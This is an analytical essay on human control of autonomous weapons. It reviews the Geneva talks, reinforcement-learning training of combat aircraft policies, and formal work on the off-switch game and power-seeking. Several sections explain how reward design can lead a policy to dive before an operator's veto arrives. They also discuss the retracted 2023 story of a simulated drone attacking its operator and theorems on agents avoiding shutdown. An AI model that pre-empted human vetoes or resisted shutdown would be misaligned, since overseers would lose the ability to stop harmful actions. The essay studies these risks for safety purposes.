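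The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes the result similarly. The experts will keep drafting rules until 2028, and the conference left it to them to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the group keeps its consensus rule, the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block that recommendation. For now, the state that fields a weapon mostly decides whether an operator must be able to stop it.

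### Control as a decision to deploy

The dispute over word order in Geneva reflected a disagreement about whether people can control a weapon they cannot stop. The United States holds that people can exercise control through choices made before launch. According to Pakistan, the American delegation proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before the weapon's use. Israel listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate as forms of control. Türkiye's statement of 4 September rejected any reading of the text that would require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

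The ICRC, which wants a treaty, shares this position with states that want few restrictions. It told the group that the law of war requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself.

Suppose a commander knows from tests that the drone reliably finds and hits radar trucks. The commander chooses a stretch of empty desert, allows ten minutes and launches. The drone flies in low, and the truck appears on the operator's screen one second before the point of no return. On this view, the commander exercised control at launch, and the short warning does not reduce that control, just as a shell's speed does not reduce the control of the person who fires it.

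But circumstances can change after launch. Norway's delegate pointed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In Norway's view, a determination made before activation is enough in some cases but not in others. A learned policy makes this worse, because if the drone's route keeps the ambulance off the screen, the danger may never become apparent to anyone, so the duty to cancel may never arise.

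Defenders of the deployment view have a good argument for short missions. A gunner cannot recall a shell either, and the legal test is what the gunner could reasonably expect when firing. Singapore's delegate similarly said that the legal standard looks forward and does not demand perfect prediction. The argument is weaker for a six-hour mission over a town, where a great deal can change, than for a ten-minute mission over an empty desert, where little is likely to change. A gunner can also look up a shell's time of flight in a table, while the time between a drone's launch and its strike results from its training. The commander controls that interval only if somebody has measured it and set the mission's limits accordingly.

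### Control as timely intervention

Human Rights Watch and Article 36 ask for more than nominal supervision, which neither counts as control. In a 2016 briefing, Article 36 listed "a potential for timely intervention" among the key elements of meaningful human control. The ICRC also used the phrase "meaningful human control" in the title of its appeal during the November conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), although the experts' text centered on other terms.

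In the September debate, Pakistan gave perhaps the clearest argument for this view. Its delegate said that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has complied with it no matter what the weapon could do afterwards. Norway, building on an Irish proposal, wanted people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgements, including any new judgement that changing circumstances require.

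The drone's low approach fails this standard even on a mission with no ambulance, because the operator had only one second to stop it. The drone's record of obeying every stop command doesn't change this, since few commands could have arrived in time. Testers can apply the standard by measuring the time between a clear view of the target and the point of no return.

Singapore objected that some attacks leave no such interval. When missiles arrive within seconds, nobody has the cognitive capacity to intervene meaningfully. If every weapon had to wait for a person, a ship might have no defence against such attacks. Singapore's delegation also thought that requiring people to be able to give effect to their judgement throughout contradicted the idea of autonomy.

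Norway answered that the proposal did not mean constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. For a ship's gun, that may be when the crew switches the gun to automatic fire. A drone attacking a radar truck can usually circle once more while its operator looks, at some risk of being shot down. Norway's answer keeps the standard workable by making it depend on the situation, though states will disagree about which situations leave no time. It also makes it harder to excuse a weapon that has time for an operator to look but was trained not to wait.

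A rule requiring an operator veto could also encourage developers to train policies in a way that weakens the veto. A policy that loses reward whenever an operator stops it may learn to avoid being stopped. Leaving operators out of training would not solve this, because the resulting policy may ignore the stop signal. The rule would have to cover how developers score stopped attempts, which the Geneva measures do not.

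### Control as tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, rather than starting from the operator's button. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child is in control in this sense, even if no child appears.

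Their first condition, **tracking**, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, **tracing**, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

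A drone policy trained only on hitting trucks tracks trucks. To find out whether it also tracks its commander's reasons for a strike, a tester would have to change those reasons while keeping the truck the same, for example by parking an ambulance next to it, declaring a ceasefire, or cancelling the air raid that the strike was meant to support. If the drone still attacks, the policy fails the condition that it track those reasons, however accurate it is.

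The drone and its operator together might still pass, because the "system" in this account includes the people and institutions around the machine. If the operator sees the ambulance and stops the dive, the system as a whole has responded to the reason for stopping, even though the policy alone did not. A veto is one way for human reasons to influence the weapon. The low approach weakens that influence until the system no longer tracks those reasons, even though the button works and the drone obeys it.

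Tracing may fail as well. The developers chose the reward but perhaps never noticed that it favoured short warnings. The commander saw a good hit rate, and the operator saw a truck for one second. If nobody understood that training had shortened the time for a veto, it is hard to trace the strike back to any one person. If a test engineer had written the problem down and a senior official had approved the drone anyway, the strike would trace back to that official.

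This account does not strictly require a human veto. A weapon that reliably broke off its attack for ambulances and ceasefires could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching. This makes the account hard to use as a rule for weapons, because tracking depends on what a system would do in situations that have not occurred, and trials cannot cover them all. A drone might break off for every ambulance in a thousand trials and then dive at a truck beside a school bus, because no one had thought to include a bus in the trials. A government could declare that its weapon tracks human reasons, and an inspector would struggle to refute it.

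Part of the reply is that the other two views depend on the same kind of evidence. A commander who relies on tested limits and an official who concludes that operators will have enough time are both extrapolating from trials. Testers can at least use the tracking condition to decide what to vary, but not to decide when they have varied it enough. That leaves a practical case for a veto, although the theory does not require one. An operator can respond to a school bus that nobody put in the simulator, provided that the drone shows it in time.

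## How a combat policy is trained and where the veto enters

An operator can call off a strike on a truck beside a school bus only if the drone flies in a way that leaves time to see the bus, and training largely determines how it flies. The most detailed public account of such training comes from the AlphaDogfight trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held in 2019 and 2020. In the trials, AI agents fought simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between fighter aircraft. AI agents have since flown real F-16s, but their developers have published much less about their training.

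### Inside the AlphaDogfight simulator

DARPA chose eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin, to produce software that could fly a simulated F-16 and beat another in a one-on-one gunfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and the practice opponents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains in close detail the method used by Lockheed Martin's team, which came second.

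The simulator calculated the physics of both aircraft faster than real time, and the agent acted fifty times per simulated second. At each step it observed the position, speed, attitude and health of both aircraft, as well as its own fuel. These readings contained no sensor error, an advantage no pilot has.

The agent had four controls: the ailerons, the elevator, the rudder and the throttle. It had no trigger. The opponent lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone ahead of the agent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

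D = (3000 − d) / 2500

which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000. A fight ended when either aircraft ran out of health, which also happened if it dropped below 1,000 feet, or when 300 seconds had passed.

An operator in the loop approves the shot, but this simulator had no trigger, so aiming and shooting were the same act. A policy trained there has never had to wait for permission with a target lined up. If engineers later gave a human the trigger, they could not tell from the policy's training whether the aircraft would hold its aim, close in further or fly past while the human decided.

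### The published reward terms

The simulator's score depended on damage dealt. An untrained policy rarely points its nose at the opponent, so it almost always scores zero and the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Pope and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress towards the goal. They trained three specialist policies, then a selector that chose among them ten times a second.

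One specialist, called Control Zone, learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its reward at each step was the sum of six terms:

| Term | What it scores | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Pointing at the opponent from behind its tail | +1 at best, −1 at worst |
| Closure | Approaching the opponent from behind | +1 at 500 feet per second, less at short range |
| Own gun | Nose within about one degree of the opponent, at gun range | Up to +3 |
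| Opponent's gun | The opponent achieving the same | Down to −3 |
| Altitude | Flying below about 1,300 feet | Down to −4 |
| Overshoot | Getting too close behind the opponent | Down to −2 |

The other two specialists were "shooters". The team replaced their position term with one that depended only on where the agent's own nose pointed. A head-on pass gives Control Zone the full −1 for position but gives the shooters the best possible value. The shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head on, though nobody had programmed them to do so. Pope and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the changed term. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards are prone to encouraging behaviour the designers did not intend.

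The selector also did worse without the extra terms. One version, trained on the two gun terms alone, won 91 more fights than it lost over 300 tests. Two later versions used the same specialists but added terms for aim and altitude, and they won 119 and 126 more than they lost, although the team had also changed the starting positions. Developers who want a capable policy have good reason to add terms, and could in principle add one for how much time a supervisor gets.

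Lockheed Martin's team had no such term. Its settings also favoured early rewards. The discount factor was 0.99 per step and the specialists took fifty steps a second, so a reward one second away counted for about 61 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8 per cent. Five seconds is not long for an operator to study a video image. Fights sometimes ended one step after the first good aim, so the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten when training the shooters, to give them more practice at firing.

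People influenced these policies during training. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched replays of the specialist policies, and the team adjusted the rewards until it was satisfied with the behaviour. In Geneva, the United States counts such human judgment before use as a form of control, but it does not allow anyone to stop a particular attack.

### Self-play and the 2020 results

A policy that trains against one opponent learns to beat that opponent in particular. To avoid this, the Applied Physics Laboratory trained the best of its practice agents by **self-play**, in which the newest version fights a pool of stored copies of earlier ones. Once the newest version wins often enough, the software adds a frozen copy of it to the pool and the process repeats. Lockheed Martin's agent started against easy scripted opponents. After winning more than half of those fights, it trained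 against itself and a pool of thirty opponents, and it more often fought the ones it had trouble beating. A specialist took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week.

Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the August 2020 final. Its agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, 5–0. According to DeMay and colleagues, it won mainly with quick kills as the two aircraft first met. Pope and colleagues report the same 5–0 score for Lockheed Martin's agent against a graduate of the course.

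The scores show that reinforcement learning can produce expert flying and aiming under these rules. They are weaker evidence about real combat, since the agents had perfect information and the human flew in a virtual-reality headset. The fights also didn't test the decision whether to attack, because each had one hostile opponent and the agent never had a reason to leave it alone.

### Safety pilots on the X-62A

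DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put AI agents into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. After the first flights, in December 2022, DARPA (2023) reported "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major problems. The agents flew against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong.

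Small differences in a policy's outputs can matter when it acts fifty times a second. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by around a millionth on a different type of graphics processor. Over a whole fight, this was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. They fixed this by cutting off the extra decimals during training. A test of how much time a policy leaves its operator could be inaccurate for the same reason if it ran on different hardware from the aircraft's.

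The X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, including nose-to-nose dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, according to DefenseScoop (2024). DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) presents these as the first such tests in the air. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters that asking who won did not necessarily capture the nuance of the testing, according to Breaking Defense.

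Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but did not have to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents flew safely but weak evidence about a veto, because the pilots were guarding against a crash and had no real attack to call off. Disengaging the AI also took the policy off the controls, so the flights did not test how the policy would respond to an order to stop. And since no pilot disengaged the AI in a dogfight, the flights cannot show whether a pilot would have been quick enough to prevent a shot.

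### What flew in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025 the Air Force was fitting the X-62A with new mission systems, including provision for a radar (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing*, 2025). In April 2026 AI agents used an infrared sensor on the aircraft to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, adds that engineers tested safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. Such rules restrain an agent from outside, regardless of how its developers trained it.

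In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet that engineers had converted under a programme called VENOM. A pilot in the cockpit can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA calls this human-on-the-loop testing, but here the pilot oversees the flying of the aircraft, not the choice of a target. By September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights and the next step was combat beyond visual range. Anduril's Fury, a prototype of the robot wingmen that the Air Force plans to buy, has flown alongside F-35 fighters (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

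None of this establishes that the agents were trained with reinforcement learning. The official accounts of the April intercepts and the VENOM flights refer only to AI agents, without giving a training method. The VENOM aircraft will serve a DARPA programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, but the name is not evidence of how the agents were trained. For the 2023 dogfights, the Air Force used the term "machine learning", which includes other methods besides reinforcement learning. The Fury's flights show that it can fly alongside crewed fighters, but not how its software was developed.

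In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a network to fly a small Dutch interceptor into long-range attack drones of the Shahed type. The network receives images of the target from a single camera and directly sets the throttle and control surfaces. A pilot on the ground chooses the target, points the interceptor at it, checks that the camera has detected it and then switches the policy on. Three of six runs against a real, manoeuvring target drone ended in a successful interception, with the pilots taking over at the last moment to avoid a collision.

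*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes a policy that ranks incoming drones by threat, which brings reinforcement learning closer to the engagement decision. The policy's developers intend the ranking as advice to a human operator, who approves or changes it.

These are research systems and test aircraft, so we can't assume that a fielded autonomous weapon learned in the same way. A weapon can select and attack targets using rules that engineers wrote by hand, and the Harpy was finding and attacking radars decades before the AlphaDogfight trials. Pope and colleagues noted in 2021 that the autonomous flight software then in service, such as autopilots and terrain avoidance, was still rule-based. Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether that has changed. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat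 Agents* (2026) explains that developers train in simulators partly because even the flight data they would need are often classified.

### When the simulator contains no veto

Only Lockheed Martin's agent and the Dutch interceptor have a published list of everything that could end a training episode, and neither list includes an operator's stop. The interceptor's episodes ended when it hit, missed or lost its target, stalled, came too close to the ground, left the permitted area or ran out of time. Neither agent's reward depended on a supervisor. Classified programmes may well differ, but the operator is absent from training in the weapons work that outsiders can check. Research on larger formations of aircraft has a similar gap, since it still rewards each agent individually and the reward includes no information about allies.

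A policy trained this way cannot have learned to avoid vetoes, but it may still leave an operator very little time. The interceptor's reward included a bonus for hitting the target, which shrank over time, and all of the more than 120 policies that van Hamersveld and colleagues trained went to full throttle immediately. The one they flew learned to throttle back when it had lost sight of its target for a while. It began doing this after they reduced the reward for speed and raised the reward for keeping the target in view. Developers can therefore change how hastily a policy commits without simulating an operator.

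The effect of a veto depends partly on how the engineers connect it. If the stop is only a message to the network, the network's response is unknown. If the stop disconnects the network, as in the X-62A and the interceptor, it takes effect whatever the policy outputs, as long as the switch and any radio link work. The interceptor pilot's control sticks had no effect while the policy was on, but the pilot could always switch the policy off.

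That switch was useful. On the first run against the target drone, the camera software detected a bird or another aircraft, and the people on the ground mistook it for the target. The detection faded just as the policy took over. Six seconds into the run, after 3.7 seconds without any detection, the interceptor was still flying normally towards where its software estimated the target to be. Van Hamersveld and colleagues attribute this to training with simulated gaps in the camera's view. A policy that keeps flying through such gaps will also keep flying towards a mistaken target, so someone has to notice the mistake and intervene.

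The flights also showed what can happen when a policy runs past the end of its training episodes. In the simulator, every episode stopped at interception. In flight, the interceptor could pass straight through its virtual target, so the network kept running. It had not been trained for this situation, and it turned sharply to get the target back into view. The same uncertainty applies to a weapon that regains control after an operator interrupts it. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using simulated civil drones whose networks keep a memory of recent events. An ordinary policy of this kind was more likely to collide with other traffic after a temporary override.

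### When a veto ends the episode

Developers could instead put an operator into the simulator, as in the earlier example of the drone and the radar truck. The simplest way is to end the episode, with no further reward, when the operator says stop. This takes little programming because the simulator already ends episodes for crashes and timeouts.

The policy can now learn which situations tend to come before a stop. Whether it can use this depends on what its actions can change. Clark (2026) makes a similar point in *The Veto Variable*, arguing that the chance of being overridden gives a goal-directed agent an incentive only if some action would reduce that chance and be worth what the agent gives up by taking it. If the simulated operator stops episodes at random, with the same probability every second, the drone can lower its risk of being stopped only by finishing sooner. If the operator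 reacts to what the video shows, the drone can also lower that risk by showing less.

A stop can sometimes raise a policy's total score. Lockheed Martin's shooters earned positive reward only while they had the opponent in their sights, and otherwise mostly collected penalties. A shooter with an enemy on its tail would score higher if the fight ended early, so training could favour behaviour that provokes a stop. By contrast, a stop can only lower the expected score of the drone that earns reward only for a hit.

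Losing the remaining reward may also teach the policy less than expected. Van Hamersveld and colleagues at first ended an episode whenever the interceptor raised its nose too steeply into the airflow, which risks a stall. Many episodes ended this way without the policy learning to stay within the limit, so they added a penalty that grew as the aircraft approached it. These stops enforced a flight limit rather than a human veto, and a different algorithm might have learned to avoid them. Still, the case is a reason to test whether a policy has learned to avoid stops rather than infer this from the reward alone.

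When such a weapon enters service, its response to a real operator is still unknown. The policy has adapted to a simulated operator, whose reaction time and reasons for stopping a strike were guesses. A real operator may be slower, or may stop strikes for reasons the simulator never included. And because each stop ended the training episode, the policy was never trained on what to do next, such as turning away and flying home.

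### When interruptions do not count

The third option is to keep the simulated operator but change the training rule so that interruptions do not affect what the policy learns to prefer. Conrad and colleagues describe this research, known as safe interruptibility, as developing algorithms that neither seek nor prevent interruptions.

Including interruptions in training is not enough to achieve this. In their own simulator, an override lasts for a limited time and the episode then continues, but the reward still depends on the manoeuvres the aircraft carries out. The policy is therefore rewarded or penalised for the supervisor's choices, and it also receives a small penalty for each step. Earlier theoretical work that they summarise found that some learning agents ignore such changes to their actions, while others adapt to avoid changes that lower their reward. In an experiment with non-military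 robots, *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) let a human's action replace the machine's with a probability of 80 per cent. Training became much harder and produced a sub-optimal policy.

The drone's two approaches show what a successful adjustment would do. When a stop forfeited the reward, the low approach behind trees had the higher average. If stops do not count, both approaches average about 74, and training would no longer favour the trees. Leaving the operator out of the simulator would give the same two values, but only a policy trained with interruptions is exposed to the stop signal and, if its episodes continue after a stop, trained on what to do next.

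The adjustment removes only the preference that comes from the stops themselves. If the low approach happened to reach the truck two steps sooner, discounting would make it worth about 75 against 74, and training would still favour it. So even if the developers had adjusted the training rule perfectly, they still wouldn't know at deployment whether the operator gets enough time.

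## When being stopped costs the policy reward

In the earlier comparison of a high and a low approach, the drone always reached the truck unless the operator stepped in. But if a veto ends a training episode and forfeits the reward, training can favour the hasty plan even when it misses more often.

### A worked example

Suppose a drone's policy receives a reward of 10 for destroying a truck and 0 otherwise. Under plan A, the drone circles until the operator has had time to inspect the target. The operator vetoes the strike in 30 per cent of missions, and the drone always hits the truck in the rest, so the expected reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Under plan B, the drone dives before a veto can arrive. It misses 20 per cent of the time because it rushes, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

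If an early version of the policy uses each plan half the time, its average return is 7.5. Episodes with plan B average half a point more and episodes with plan A half a point less, so each round of training tends to make plan B more likely. Each episode returns either 10 or 0, so the difference is hard to distinguish from chance at first. It becomes clear after a few hundred attempts at each plan, and training includes many thousands.

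The commander would choose plan A. Suppose the operator's vetoes are all correct, and that in 30 missions out of 100 an ambulance has pulled up or a ceasefire has begun. Suppose also that the commander values a wanted hit at +10 and an unwanted one at −20, and that hasty dives miss equally often in both kinds of mission.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted hits per 100 missions | 70 | 56 |
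| Unwanted hits per 100 missions | 0 | 24 |
| Average training reward | 7 | 8 |
| Average value to the commander | 7 | 0.8 |

Plan B destroys fewer of the right trucks and carries out 24 strikes that the operator would have stopped. Yet the policy never resists an order under this plan. No veto reaches it in time, though it might break off promptly if one did.

These figures leave out time, and counting it increases plan B's lead. If plan B hits after 20 steps and plan A after 30, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces their values to about 6.5 and 5.2, and plan B's lead grows from 14 to 26 per cent. A time penalty has a similar effect. If each step subtracts 0.05 from the reward and vetoes come at the end of the flight, plan B is worth 7 and plan A 5.5, even without discounting. Steeper discounting has a much larger effect. At the rate Lockheed Martin's team used in the AlphaDogfight trials,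 one extra second of waiting would cut plan A's value to about 4.2, compared with 8 for plan B.

The incentive vanishes if the operator rarely intervenes or the early dive often fails. Without discounting, training favours the dive only if its success rate is higher than the share of missions the operator lets through. If the dive works 80 per cent of the time, the break-even veto rate is 20 per cent, or about 12 per cent with the ten-step delay and a discount factor of 0.99. Plan A would still earn more reward if the operator vetoed one mission in ten. Training with a diligent simulated operator, who catches more bad strikes, therefore favours the early dive more than training with a careless one.

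The policy also has no incentive to preempt a veto if the drone can't make one less likely, or if developers suitably reward the policy for missions the operator stops.

### The "rogue drone" story of 2023

The best-known story about a drone and a veto comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. According to PolitiFact, he said that training had reinforced destroying the missiles as the preferred outcome, so the AI responded to "no-go" decisions by attacking the operator. In his account, after further training taught it not to kill the operator, it started destroying the communication tower the operator used.

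The Air Force had not run any such simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* reports that the Air Force said the remarks were "taken out of context". Gizmodo quotes Hamilton as saying that the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and would not need to run it to see that it was "a plausible outcome".

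The story is therefore not evidence that a trained policy has ever attacked its operator, but it does illustrate the scoring fault in the worked example. If the reward counts destroyed missile sites and gives nothing for obeying a no-go, any action that prevents no-go orders can raise the average reward. The story also shows why penalizing particular actions may not be enough, since a policy penalized for killing the operator could still attack the tower.

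Hamilton's scenario needs many extra assumptions to work as an account of reinforcement learning. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy has tried, so the simulator would have to let the drone attack the operator and the tower, and the drone would have to hit them by chance often enough for training to reinforce the attacks. Attacking the tower also makes sense only if the drone may fire without an order. Hamilton's drone needed a human's final instruction, so destroying the tower would have cut off approvals along with refusals. The tower would be a more useful target with an operator on the loop, where an attack proceeds unless the operator stops it.

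Plan B requires much less, because the policy only has to vary the timing of its dive. Almost any policy would do this early in training.

### The off-switch game

The reward in the worked example is 10 for every hit, so a veto can only lower the policy's reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a different kind of agent that is meant to maximise what a human values but is unsure what that is.

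In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once and produce U, switch itself off and produce 0, or wait and let the human decide. The human knows U and, if rational, allows the action only when U is not negative. The robot knows only how likely the different values are. Waiting is then at least as good as the robot's best choice without asking:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

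E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. On the left, the human picks the better outcome in each case. On the right, the robot has to make one choice for all cases.

With the commander's values from the table, U is +10 with 70 per cent probability and −20 with 30 per cent probability. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 7, because the human allows all the good strikes and stops all the bad ones. The agent gains 6 by leaving the veto in place, the expected harm the veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value.

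Acting is worth 10 to an agent that is certain U is 10. If it expects the operator to veto 30 per cent of strikes, waiting is worth only 7, and it counts every veto as a mistake. If the operator never vetoed a strike, the agent would neither lose nor gain by waiting. A policy trained only on hits is in much the same position, because its reward for a hit is 10 whether or not an ambulance is there.

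An agent that is uncertain about U gains from waiting only if it also treats the human's decision as evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that treats being switched off as a random event. If the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p times the expected value of U, which is never more than the robot would get from the better of acting immediately and switching itself off.

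The off-switch result therefore offers little reassurance about a weapon trained in the ordinary way. Developers could get the same effect by subtracting 20 from the policy's reward for every unwanted hit, but only for the kinds of unwanted hit that the simulator contains. Plan A would then score 7 and plan B 0.8 in training as well.

### Operators who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. A toddler cannot judge whether the car is driving badly, so the car should not let the toddler switch it off. The value of waiting for a human's decision depends on how reliable the human is and how sure the agent already is.

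Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a formula that makes this easy to calculate. Waiting is worth the benefit of the good actions the human allows, minus the harm of the bad ones the human allows by mistake. If the operator in the +10/−20 example judges correctly with probability p, whether the strike is good or bad, waiting is worth

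7p − 6(1 − p)

If the operator is right 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5.7, still far more than the 1 from acting at once. Waiting is better as long as the operator is right more than about 54 per cent of the time. But if the agent has good grounds to think that 95 per cent of its strikes are wanted, acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting is better only if the operator is right more than 90 per cent of the time. A rushed operator may well be less accurate than that.

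The kind of mistake the operator makes also matters. An operator on the loop who reacts too slowly lets bad strikes through but does not stop good ones. If that operator catches half of the bad strikes, waiting is worth 7 − 3 = 4. Even if the operator catches none, the agent does no worse by waiting than by acting at once, provided that the delay itself does not reduce its reward.

In combat, waiting for the operator usually lowers the expected reward. If circling exposes the drone to air defences and lowers the expected reward by 2, the slow operator has to catch more than a third of the bad strikes for waiting to be worthwhile. The agent would skip a very slow operator's veto even though it shares the commander's values exactly.

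Making an agent less sure of itself would make it wait more often, but a drone that asked about every turn would be easy to stop and not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from.

### Agents with private information

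The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. A drone and its operator usually have different information. The drone may detect a radar signal that never reaches the operator's screen, while the operator may have heard about a ceasefire. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) showed that an agent may then do better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational human, even though both want the same outcome.

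Their example is an assistant that deletes files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does not learn which code it has. The user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when its code is modern. This raises the average to 7/4, because the pair also gets the +3 it missed when the assistant always waited.

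Sharing more information can make the agent wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also constructed cases in which letting the assistant send more messages makes it wait less. At the extremes, the agent can always wait without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows.

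These results describe the best possible pair of strategies in a single-round game where both players share a payoff and asking for human feedback carries no penalty. It is unclear how often real situations resemble the examples. Garber and colleagues also point out that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. A commander might accept a lower average payoff in return for a veto that works every time.

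### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The off-switch game concerns one action and one human. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked more broadly how often an agent does best by avoiding shutdown, across all the rewards that developers might choose.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently into any one of ten states, one of which is being shut down. If we assign ten different rewards to these states in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of the orders. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for environments with a finite number of states. Their result applies to "most" reward functions, meaning at least half of the ways of rearranging any given set of rewards among the states. They define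 power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and shutdown removes nearly all of it.

The theorem covers optimal policies, but trained networks seldom act optimally, and the shutdown result assumes that the agent doesn't discount the future. The theorem also counts all the rearrangements equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They proved similar tendencies for many decision procedures that developers can redirect from one goal to another by changing a setting.

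Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the argument to trained agents. Many different goals can fit the same training record. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent that always found the coin at the end of the level could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent that can choose to shut down in a situation it never met in training.

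A goal consistent with training may make shutdown the best choice. Swapping the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to another new state, one the agent could return to repeatedly, produces a goal that fits the training record equally well but makes staying on the best choice. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine states, that is at least 90 per cent.

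The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit its training, and that no reward is negative. It also requires a finite environment, a discount factor close to 1, and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. The last condition fits the drone poorly, because the drone could ignore a stop signal and be back in a state it saw in training a second later.

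Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting what agents will do by counting states. If developers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, the same reasoning would imply that most agents tend to go there. If that seems absurd because an agent would value Dreamland much as it values shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to behavior. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

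Suppose the drone flies home when stopped and can park in any of a thousand places. This adds a thousand states to the count in favour of being stopped, but none of them earns any reward, so plan B is still worth 8 and plan A 7. When the reward is known, comparing the plans directly is better than counting possible rewards.

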